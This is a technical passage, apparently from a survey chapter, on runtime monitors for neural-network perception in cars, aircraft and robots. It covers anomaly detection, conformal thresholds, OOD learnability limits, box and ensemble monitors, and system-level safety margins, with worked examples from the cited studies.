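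*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained on 142 million images. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and produces a vector of 384 numbers for each. One variant of the detector compares every patch with patches from normal drives. Another first finds the outlines of objects and averages the vectors within each outline. Both ignore very small suspicious areas, which reduces false alarms.

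They tested these detectors and GPT-4o, an OpenAI vision-language model that takes images and text as input, in a driving simulator. Some scenes had objects that don't belong on a road, such as a robot or an elephant. Others combined familiar things in misleading ways, based on real incidents in which a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights confused Tesla cars.

| Detector | Traffic lights on a truck | Stop sign on a billboard | Foreign objects | False-alarm rate, all scenes |
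| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 12% | 62% | 3% |
| Image patches | 37% | 4% | 57% | 36% |
| Whole objects | 54% | 17% | 37% | 17% |

The three middle columns give the share of anomalies that each detector found. None of these results is good enough for a car. The patch detector nearly always missed the stop sign on the billboard, which makes sense because only the combination is unusual. Stop signs and billboards both appear in normal scenes, so every patch has a close match in the database. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that the patch detector responds to visual novelty rather than to meaning. In one scene it flagged a Cybertruck, which did not appear in the normal drives, but missed the traffic lights on it. Many of its false alarms came from vegetation and unusual buildings.

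A larger database of normal drives would probably reduce the false alarms but would not help with the billboard. A vision-language model could in principle work out that a printed stop sign doesn't apply, although GPT-4o mostly failed to. That version dates from November 2024, and much stronger models have come out since, so the comparison is weak evidence of what such models can do now. Another problem is that large models can take several seconds to answer. Ronecker and colleagues describe an earlier system that addresses this by running a fast check on embeddings and calling a slower language model only when something looks odd.

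### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a neural network with two halves. The encoder E compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder D rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train both on normal images only, in the hope that the network will rebuild anything else badly. The anomaly score is the average squared error over the n pixel values:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big\lVert x - D(E(x)) \big\rVert^2$$

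Ji and colleagues tested this on dashboard-camera videos, each of which contains one anomaly, such as a collision or a car leaving the road. They trained on the normal opening parts of 3,275 videos and tested on 1,490 others. They measured *AUROC*, the probability that a random anomalous frame gets a higher score than a random normal one, which is 50% for guessing. A standard autoencoder reached 58.7%, and only 51.2% when the car with the camera was not involved in the anomaly.

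The poor result for distant accidents comes from averaging the error over the whole image. If a crash ahead fills 0.5% of the image and the error there is ten times the usual level, the average error rises by only 4.5%, which may be less than the rise from an ordinary change of scenery. An autoencoder that rebuilt the scene's motion and depth instead of its colours reached 64.1%. The full system of Ji and colleagues also predicts the next frame and models how road users normally move, individually and relative to each other. It reached 75.1%, but still ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order.

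Published figures for such detectors can be too optimistic. Earlier papers often rescaled the scores within each video so that the highest was always 1. This assumes that every video contains an anomaly. A car also can't rescale scores this way on the road, because the highest score isn't available until the drive is over.

### Conformal p-values

A threshold taken from a finite sample is only an estimate, and the real false-alarm rate may differ from the intended one. *Conformal* methods replace the estimate with a guarantee. Following Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, engineers set aside n normal inputs for calibration and calculate their scores S_1, …, S_n. With higher scores for stranger inputs, the *conformal p-value* of a new input x is

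$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : S_i \ge s(x)\,\}}{n+1}$$

where # counts the calibration inputs that score at least as high as x. The detector raises an alarm if p(x) is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the engineers can accept.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, a 2026 paper, uses 19 successful runs for calibration and α = 0.05. The smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so the detector raises an alarm only if a new run scores higher than all 19. If the new run is also normal and the order of the 20 runs doesn't matter, each run is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20.

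Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability*: the calibration inputs and the new normal input would be just as likely in any other order. If it holds, then

$$P\big(p(x) \le \alpha\big) \le \alpha$$

for any normal input x, whatever the shape of the score distribution. As Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, note, the proof does not depend on how well the score separates anomalies from normal inputs. A detector that ignored the image and returned a random number would also keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%. It would catch about 5% of the anomalies. The theorem therefore gives no limit on missed anomalies, and it could not, because the calibration uses none.

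The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With 19 independent runs and α = 0.05, about 14% of calibration sets would give a detector with a real false-alarm rate above 10%. Engineers with only one calibration set can't tell whether it is one of these. Bates and colleagues give a stricter version of the p-value that holds for all but a chosen small fraction of calibration sets, but it can miss more anomalies.

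Exchangeability is hard to achieve in a running system. A thousand near-identical frames of one landing contain much less information than a thousand separate landings. One remedy is to treat a whole run as a single observation and use its highest score, as in the surgical test. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this approach to bound the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run.

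The guarantee on false alarms assumes exchangeability. Like the dry road in the braking proof, this is an assumption about the environment, and it can fail when conditions change between runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a detector for a two-armed robot, lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as reasons why the guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), on monitoring robots that follow spoken or written instructions, points out that engineers have no data from unseen tasks when they calibrate. If engineers calibrated a runway detector on summer approaches, the first snow could raise its false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 100% without contradicting the theorem.

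### One hundred anomalies in a million frames

Even a detector that meets its guaranteed false-alarm rate can be unusable if anomalies are rare. Suppose a camera records 1,000,000 frames, of which 100 are anomalous, and the detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, it will correctly flag 95 anomalous frames and wrongly flag 49,995 normal ones.

| | Anomalous frames | Normal frames |
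| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 95 | 49,995 |
| No alarm | 5 | 949,905 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about one in 527. At the drone's 15 images per second, a million images would take 18.5 hours, with 45 false alarms a minute. That may be tolerable if an alarm only discards one image, but not if it warns a pilot.

For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one normal frame in 10,500. A conformal detector would need at least 10,500 calibration inputs to operate at that rate, because its smallest possible p-value with n calibration inputs is 1/(n+1). Even if all 7,868 LARD images inside the approach cone were used for calibration, the detector could never raise an alarm at that rate. A stricter threshold also lowers recall, often steeply.

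When nobody needs an immediate decision, engineers can limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of m inputs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, where α is the target rate. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works on average. Flagging 100 of a million frames with a target of 20% requires p-values of 0.002% or less, and so about 50,000 calibration frames.

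Engineers can also add a filter after the detector. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to flag anomalies in a robot's camera images, then a second stage to remove the harmless ones, such as an irrelevant change in the background. This reduces false alarms without a stricter threshold, but the filter can also remove a real failure, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover that mistake.

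### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector with none of these problems, which recognised every OOD input and never raised an alarm on any other. They wanted to find out how many of a network's errors it would catch. The simulation was easy because experimenters know which of their test images are OOD.

The experiments used three standard collections of small images as normal data: CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each collection with nine sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Three sets contained classes that the network had no label for, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the normal test images, and three contained images manipulated by standard attack algorithms. Combining these 27 OOD datasets with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

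The perfect detector's median recall on novel classes was below 0.93, so in a typical scenario it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on images with a changed appearance and on manipulated images, and it also rejected many correct answers in both groups.

The missed errors are in-distribution errors, and their share depends heavily on the mix of images. The classifier in the brightness example from Guérin and colleagues was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, so it would make 630 errors on 10,000 of them:

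| Added to 10,000 ordinary images | All errors | Errors caught by a perfect detector | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 of novel classes | 10,630 | 10,000 (94%) | 0 |
| 10,000 brightened (55.2% accuracy) | 5,110 | 4,480 (88%) | 5,520 |
| 100 of novel classes | 730 | 100 (14%) | 0 |

The last row is closer to ordinary operation, where novel objects are rare. Test sets with as many unusual images as normal ones therefore make the detector look better than it would in ordinary operation. The 93% recall is not an estimate for a real car or aircraft.

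Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors in all 54 scenarios. Two of them use feature vectors and four use the network's output scores. Their ranking depended on whether the target was the network's errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the feature vectors of the training images, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images, so an engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could pick the wrong one for detecting errors. Leaving out the training images that the network had misclassified raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

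Later research has mostly shown that real detectors fall far short of the perfect one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image classifiers with common monitors based on output scores. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, these monitors also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the out-of-distribution images.

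### When detection is learnable

Better engineering might close part of that gap, but there are also mathematical limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether an algorithm trained only on normal data can come arbitrarily close to the best possible detector as the amount of data grows. The same algorithm had to do this for every combination of normal and out-of-distribution (OOD) data in some large class. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that if the class includes all combinations, no algorithm can do this.

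Unusual inputs are hard to detect because some of them look like normal ones. An image of a runway in light haze might come from a normal flight or from the start of a flight in fog. A detector will miss some anomalies if it accepts such images and raise false alarms if it rejects them. The better choice depends on how common the foggy flights are, which can't be learned from a collection of normal images.

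Fang and colleagues then assume that normal and OOD inputs never overlap. Detection is still not learnable in general if the detector can accept infinitely many inputs and comes from a family with a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility in the error bound for the runway detector. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size usually meet both conditions. In supervised learning, by contrast, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that more data will help.

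*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended this result to detectors of any kind, even if the amount of data they need may vary without limit from case to case. For example, if the training images come from descent angles of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 degrees, nothing in them rules out that 3.05 degrees is anomalous. However many angles the engineers add, there will always be gaps between them.

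In practice, engineers assume that an input very close to normal ones is also normal. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable under a version of this assumption, in which every OOD input is more than some known distance τ from every possible normal input. Their method for this case amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector, which accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the normal region. Detection is also learnable if normal and OOD data don't overlap and the probability density of either one changes smoothly enough.

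These positive results are of limited use because knowing τ requires having seen the anomalies. The number of examples needed to fill the normal region also grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, as does the number of intervals for the approach cone.

The impossibility theorems, however, concern a detector that must work for every anomaly anyone could construct. They do not show that a particular detector will miss a particular anomaly, such as an elephant on a motorway. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do reasonably well because real data are better behaved than the worst case. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style. They advise that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

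### Strange features and different origins

Li and colleagues make a different objection. They argue that most methods measure whether an input's features are unusual or whether the classifier is uncertain, which is not the same as measuring whether the input comes from a different distribution. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two were nearly the same.

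This objection is weaker when an input anomaly detector uses features from a network with much broader training. To measure how much weaker, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal and out-of-distribution (OOD) images, although a real detector could never be trained on the OOD images it has to detect. The classifier's remaining errors show how much the features themselves fail to distinguish. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, its AUROC on a difficult set of images was more than 5 percentage points below the perfect score of 1.

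Real detectors did even worse, largely because they have no way to identify the relevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But choosing the best features for one kind of OOD image made other kinds harder to detect, and nobody can choose them before knowing what the anomalies look like.

It might seem better to model the probability density p(x) of normal inputs directly and flag inputs where it is low. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

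$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

The numerator depends on the anomalies. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data that follow a bell curve centered on 0 and OOD data that follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives 3 and −3 the same low density, but 3 is far more likely to be OOD. Ranking inputs by this density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while the crude rule "larger numbers are more suspicious" gives 0.92. The crude rule does better only because its author knew which side the anomalies would be on.

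Engineers can supply such knowledge by training a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice. This approach suits anomalies that engineers can anticipate, such as dirt on a lens, but they could often write a rule for those instead.

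### Conditions nobody wrote down

The main argument for a learned detector is that it can respond to something missing from every specification. A check on the approach cone, for example, would never flag an elephant on the runway. Ji and colleagues give this ability as a reason to train on normal data alone, and some of the evidence supports the argument. The patch detector found 57% of the foreign objects in the simulator without any examples of them, and the drone's edge measure would have revealed the tape on the lens, which the ODD monitor could not detect.

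Learned detectors work best for conspicuous changes. The first LARD specification omits a second runway beside the intended one, but a detector may miss it too, because it looks much like any other runway and its image may lie close to the training data. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Vegetation and a robot can get the same score, so the recovery action has to suit both.

False alarms are much less of a problem after a flight than during it. Engineers can sort the day's frames by anomaly score and look at the top few hundred, which takes perhaps half an hour. If they find a drag-racing strip, they can collect more images of such places or exclude airports that have one from the operating limits. Either change protects later flights even if the detector misses the next strip.

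## Monitors that watch the model itself

A model monitor predicts a network's errors from values the network produces, either in its inner layers or at its output. In principle, it can predict errors even on ordinary images. An input anomaly detector gives an image the same score whichever network processes it, so the score can't depend on whether that network's output is correct.

### A target that depends on the model

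For a network f with model scope D_f, Guérin and colleagues define the perfect monitor as

$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means "reject". Suppose two networks learn from the same images, and on a new photograph of a cat one answers "cat" and the other "dog". The photograph is equally ordinary for both, so a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector accepts it both times. The perfect model monitor accepts it for the first network and rejects it for the second.

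Nobody can build this monitor, because it needs the right answer. Real monitors look for indirect signs of error, and many of their methods come from OOD research. Dario and colleagues count any method that reads a network's internal values or outputs as a model monitor, whatever its inventors called it. When such a monitor raises an alarm, an engineer can't tell whether the image was unusual or the network made an error on an ordinary one. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to drop a single image, but it matters when deciding whether to collect new training data.

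Retraining changes what the internal values mean, as well as the model scope. A neuron that responded to white stripes may respond to dark tarmac afterwards, making limits fitted to its old values useless. Engineers therefore have to refit the monitor after retraining.

Even a monitor that doesn't read the network needs to be tested again after the network is trained further. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a conventional program that used a laser scanner to trigger emergency braking. They tested the network at five successive stages of training. In the lightest traffic, its crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.95 to 0.29 per kilometre, but the share of crashes that the monitor prevented also fell, from 76% to 57%. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the network from the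 fifth stage crashed 26% less often than the one from the second stage when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A monitor catches 90% of one kind of error and 10% of another. A network makes 80 errors of the first kind and 20 of the second, so the monitor misses 26. Retraining reduces the first kind to 20 but raises the second to 30. The network now makes half as many errors, but the monitor misses 29 of them. The simulated drivers were far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues present their figures only to show that the effect exists. They conclude that engineers must reassess the network and monitor together after every change.

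### Confidence and energy scores

The last layer of a classifier produces a number z_i, a *logit*, for each class. The *softmax* function turns the logits into values that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest monitor rejects an answer if the largest p_i is below a threshold. A monitor based on *energy* instead uses

$$\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and rejects low values. Suppose one image has the logits 10, 6 and 5, and another has 5, 1 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the first class 97.6% in both cases. The energy scores are 10.02 and 5.02. If images that the network gets right usually score around 10, the second image looks suspicious, which the softmax values alone would not reveal.

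Softmax values can be high even when no available answer is right. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, it assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to some digit. Dividing every logit by 3 before applying softmax lowered these values, and a cut-off of 0.6 removed many of the clothing images while accuracy on digits remained good. However, clothing was the only unfamiliar material in the test, which Cheng and colleagues themselves cite as an example of poor data collection.

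An object detector gives a confidence score to each box it predicts. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues discards boxes with a confidence below 0.695. This can remove false detections, but it can't reveal a missed runway, because there is no box to score. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) describes an alarm that searches a detector's internal features for traces of traffic signs the detector missed.

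### Boxes around internal values

A box monitor records the range of each neuron in one layer over the training images. With f_i(x) for the value of neuron i on image x and δ for a small margin, the limits are

$$m_i = \min_x f_i(x) - \delta, \qquad M_i = \max_x f_i(x) + \delta$$

The monitor rejects a new image if any neuron falls outside its limits.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons. Six correctly classified training images give the pairs (1, 4), (1.5, 4.5), (2, 5), (6, 1), (6.5, 1.5) and (7, 2). With δ = 0.5, the box extends from 0.5 to 7.5 for the first neuron and from 0.5 to 5.5 for the second. A seventh training image, which the network misclassified, gives (2, 9). Including it raises the second neuron's upper limit to 9.5. Engineers can also sort the points into clusters and draw a separate box around each, which here gives one box for the first three images and another for the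 next three.

| New image | One box, all seven images | One box, six correct images | Two boxes, six correct images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.8, 4.2) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| (1.8, 8) | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| (4, 3) | Accept | Accept | Reject |

A single bad training image can therefore leave a large gap in what the monitor catches. This is why removing the misclassified training images raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box, the box monitor that Guérin and colleagues tested, from 0.75 to 0.77. The gain is statistically clear but small, with two more errors caught per hundred, and recall varied far more between scenarios. Average precision was 0.68 either way, so about one in three rejected answers was correct.

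Real layers have many more neurons, which makes false alarms more likely. If each of 100 neurons had an independent 1% chance of leaving its range on a good image, the monitor would reject 63% of good images. One variant therefore allows a fixed number of violations. Another records only which neurons are on or off, and accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most a few neurons.

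Boxes can also support a proof. Verifying a large network for every possible image is infeasible, but Cheng and colleagues describe how engineers can start from the monitored layer and prove that no values inside the box lead to a specified dangerous output, such as a steering command beyond a fixed angle. The box is then the assumption in an assume-guarantee contract, and the monitor checks for every image that the layer's values fall inside it. This method only excludes outputs that are dangerous whatever the image shows. It can't exclude most wrong positions for a runway corner, because they are usually within the normal range of outputs.

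### Disagreement among models

Disagreement among several networks trained for the same task is another sign of error. Suppose five networks place a runway corner at horizontal pixels 412, 413, 412, 414 and 413. Their standard deviation is below one pixel. On another image, their outputs are 395, 413, 431, 408 and 440, with a standard deviation of 16 pixels. A monitor would reject this second image because the spread is far above the two-pixel error that matters in a landing.

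Five networks take about five times as much computation as one. *Monte Carlo dropout* takes less computation to train because it uses a single network. It runs that network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Both methods measure only how much the answers agree, and the answers may all be wrong in the same way.

### Consistency rules

Outputs can also contradict each other over time. If a detector finds a pedestrian in one image, loses the person in the next and finds them again in the one after, it probably made an error in the middle image. An engineer can write this as a rule for an object o at time t:

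$$\text{seen}(o, t-1) \wedge \text{seen}(o, t+1) \Rightarrow \text{seen}(o, t)$$

A program can check the rule only after the third image arrives. If ten images arrive per second, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 1.5 metres during the wait. An alarm that sounded as soon as an object disappeared would be faster, but it would also sound whenever somebody walked behind a parked van.

Other rules come from geometry. If an aircraft 3 kilometres from the runway approaches at 70 m/s and its camera takes 15 images per second, it gets less than 5 metres closer between images, so the runway should appear about 0.2% larger in each new image. If the detector's box doubles in width from one image to the next, at least one of the two boxes is wrong.

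These rules are formal constraints like the limits of an ODD, but they apply to the network's outputs instead of its environment. As with those limits, a rule's contents may come from data, so a rule can depend on a dataset just as a learned monitor does. For example, Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that divides the image into regions, records the sizes and positions of the training objects in each, and raises an alarm if a new object doesn't fit.

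Consistency rules require knowledge of the particular task, and checking them can be slow in a crowded scene. They also miss errors that persist across images. For example, failing to detect the same pedestrian in every image does not violate the rule above.

### Learned predictors of failure

Engineers can also train a second network to predict when the first will fail. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a classifier of speed-limit signs:

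1. They took 4,110 test images, on which the classifier was 98% accurate, and added haze and blur at five levels each. This gave 25 datasets, one for each combination.
2. They measured the classifier's accuracy on each dataset.
3. They labelled every image by the accuracy on its dataset. Above 70% the car may drive normally, between 70% and 40% it must limit its speed, and below 40% it must stop or hand over to a person.
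4. They trained the monitor to predict the label from the image alone.

The monitor labeled 92% of the test images correctly. A monitor that always output "drive normally" would have been right for 60%, since 15 of the 25 datasets had that label. The test was also fairly easy, because the random split put differently degraded copies of the same sign, at the same 25 settings, into both the training and test data.

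The labels describe conditions rather than individual answers. In a dataset where the classifier is 75% accurate, every image is labelled "drive normally", including the quarter that the classifier gets wrong. The monitor can therefore learn to recognise haze that is too thick for this classifier, but not the 2% of errors on clear images. Like an input anomaly detector, it takes only the image as input, but its labels come from the classifier's mistakes. Vardal and colleagues therefore include a step to recreate the monitor whenever engineers retrain the classifier.

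Much recent research on failure predictors concerns robots controlled by neural networks. An alarm has to come early enough to be useful. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) distinguishes the detection time, when the monitor's score first reaches its threshold, from the failure time, when the robot makes an obvious mistake or stops making progress.

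Test results can hide this difference. *EgoOddball* (2026) compared published monitors with a clock that had no sensors. On one task, the clock reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) of 0.971, while a published failure predictor reached 0.712. Successful runs stop as soon as the robot finishes, so a run that is still going after a certain time has probably failed. Elapsed time is legitimate evidence, but this clock tends to raise its alarm after the mistake. If a monitor does no better than the clock, the test has not shown that its camera helps it detect failures.

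### Thresholds for unknown threats

Most of these monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the value at which it becomes an alarm. Researchers often avoid the problem by reporting AUROC, which summarises performance over all thresholds. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied the choice itself with 24 monitors for image classifiers and nine threats, including new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. For each threat they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

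- ordinary images only, among which the classifier still makes some errors
- ordinary images and examples of the threat in question
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine

Thresholds tuned with examples of the threat in question worked best. Adding examples of the other eight threats did not help overall. When the set included all nine, the examples of the relevant threat no longer made a significant difference, because the others outweighed them. For engineers who don't know what threat to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary images alone. Engineers who want protection from unexpected threats won't have the examples that work best, and if they did, they would normally use them to train the classifier.

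The quantity to maximise also matters. A common choice is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In 116 of 864 experiments, maximising F1 produced a monitor that rejected every image. For example, if 80% of the answers in the tuning set are wrong, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Dang and colleagues avoided this by maximising the geometric mean of recall and *specificity*, the share of right answers that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of zero, so its geometric mean is also zero.

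Small calibration sets can also make thresholds unreliable. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) sets thresholds for robot monitors from 20 calibration runs and attributes the low recall of some methods to outliers among those runs. With 20 runs, a conformal threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate is the highest calibration score, as in the surgical test, so one unusual successful run can determine it.

### Checking for the runway's features

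All the scores so far measure abnormality. Valentin and colleagues instead test whether a network has found what its task requires. Their network locates the four corners of a runway. It builds on DINOv2, which describes each image patch with 384 numbers. These numbers mean little individually, so an algorithm learns a dictionary of 512 directions, or *atoms*, such that a weighted sum of eight atoms approximates the numbers for any patch.

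Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, and others to the colours of a particular simulator. To separate the two, Valentin and colleagues compared how often each atom is active in images from four sources. They labelled the half whose rates varied least across the sources "contentful" and the rest "stylistic".

The monitor combines the image's patches into one summary, giving more weight to those the network relies on, and checks which atoms are active in it. It then calculates the probability that the image contains enough relevant structure:

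$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j)}}$$

Here a_j is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise. The weights β_j can't be negative and b can't be positive, so the monitor rejects by default and active atoms can only raise the probability. If b were −3 and every weight were 1, the probability would be 5% with no active atoms, 50% with three and 95% with six. In one typical setting, training left 34 atoms with a positive weight, 78% of them contentful, and the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96.

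That figure comes from separating crops that contain a runway from crops of the same images with all four runway corners out of view, so it measures how well the monitor recognises that a runway is missing. Errors on images that do show a runway are harder to detect. On such test images, the network's median error was 1.9 pixels but its mean error was 4.4, so some errors were large. The experiment did not test whether the monitor flags them.

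Valentin and colleagues call an image "out of model scope" when the network activates too few relevant features, whereas Guérin and colleagues use the term when the network's answer is wrong. These definitions can disagree. If the network activates all the right atoms but places a corner 20 pixels from its true position, the image is in scope for Valentin and colleagues but out of scope for Guérin and colleagues.

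This monitor lets an engineer look up which features were missing. The sorting of atoms depends on the four image sources, though. If all of them show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as contentful. Valentin and colleagues leave the atoms' stability under retraining to future work.

### Monitoring the safety of the whole system

Not every error by a network endangers the system around it. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) argues that a monitor needs to follow the operational context as well as the component's outputs. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, illustrate the point with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed gravity or the pole's length or mass, the motion often differed greatly from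 the motion in training. In many of these cases the controller still kept the pole up, so an out-of-distribution detector would have raised false alarms.

Their monitor predicts a safety margin directly. For a small car that must stay more than 0.3 metres from any wall, the margin ρ is the smallest distance to a wall over the next five time steps, minus 0.3. A learned model predicts the car's path from its last five states. The monitor calculates ρ from that path and raises an alarm if it is smaller than an allowance C for prediction error. For example, if the smallest predicted distance is 0.5 metres and C is 0.25, the monitor raises an alarm because the margin is only 0.2.

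The allowance comes from *adaptive conformal prediction*, which needs no exchangeability. After each step, the monitor updates the error rate δ_t that it uses to set the allowance:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

where δ is the target error rate, γ is a small constant, and e_t is 1 if the latest allowance turned out too small and 0 otherwise. Each such error lowers δ_t and so tends to enlarge the allowance. With the values that Lin and colleagues chose (δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005), the theorem guarantees a sufficient allowance in about 80% of steps over a run of 200, approaching 90% in much longer runs. This is an average, so the errors can still cluster at sharp corners, where they matter most.

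Larger allowances cause more false alarms. The system therefore also collects its worst predictions and trains additional prediction models on them. In one test the car's controller lost 5 of its 21 laser distance readings. The results in that test, averaged over ten trials, were:

| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| With adaptive allowance | 0.56 | 0.92 |
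| With allowance and additional training | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the car's state and all obstacles. In this test, the controller lost some of its readings while the monitor still received the car's exact position. On a real car, the same broken sensor could corrupt the data that both receive. The assumption deliberately separates safety monitoring from perception, but the errors of a runway or pedestrian detector are perception errors.

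### Failing together

A monitor that uses the network's own features can't recover information that the network has discarded. The classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, so no box or distance fitted to those features could reliably reveal that it had misclassified a dog.

Shared data cause a similar problem. Suppose the people labelling a training set leave out wheelchair users. The detector learns to ignore wheelchair users, and its output still matches the labels. Removing misclassified images before fitting a box monitor therefore doesn't remove these images, and the monitor learns to treat the internal values for a missed wheelchair user as normal.

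Adding more networks helps less when their errors have a shared cause. If five networks are each wrong on 1% of images and their errors are independent, all five are wrong together on one image in ten billion. If a tenth of each network's errors come from the same gap in their shared training data, all five are wrong together on about one image in a thousand. An attacker can also search for an image that changes the network's answer while keeping its internal values inside the monitor's limits.

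*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a case where the monitor's training data were too narrow. On one set of simulated tasks, every monitor separated failed from successful attempts perfectly. On a task with cups, the best monitor detected 8 of 14 failures, with one false alarm. It detected all six failures at the second cup but none of the four at the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

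A separate sensor and separate training data reduce the overlap, but a monitor that reads a network's internal values can't be fully separate from that network. In the interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), practitioners advised against relying on monitors alone for safety, partly because engineers must then ensure "freedom from interference", meaning that a fault in the less trusted network can't disturb the safety-critical monitor. This is difficult when the network supplies the monitor's input.

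## A side-by-side test and what each approach catches

Most results so far come from testing one kind of protection on data that suited it. They are hard to compare because the tests pose very different challenges, such as a drone flying too high or a photograph of a dog. Dario and colleagues attached an ODD check, an input anomaly detector and a model monitor to the same runway detector and scored all three on the same images.

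### The detector and its monitors

After discarding the LARD images outside the approach cone, they had 6,410 for training and 1,458 for validation. They fine-tuned YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, on these images. The test set consists of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with exactly one runway in each. LARD also contains real landing footage, which they left out because the detector had trained only on synthetic images.

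The monitors work in series:

1. The ODD check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six ranges of the approach cone. The values come from the dataset's records, which stand in for satellite navigation and inertial sensors.
2. The input detector measures the same four image properties as the monitor on the landing drone. It rejects an image if any of them is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
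3. The network processes the image, and a box monitor compares the values behind each predicted box with those from correct detections in training.

The system discards an image that fails any of these checks. It saves computation to run the first two before the network, but the order doesn't affect which images get through.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

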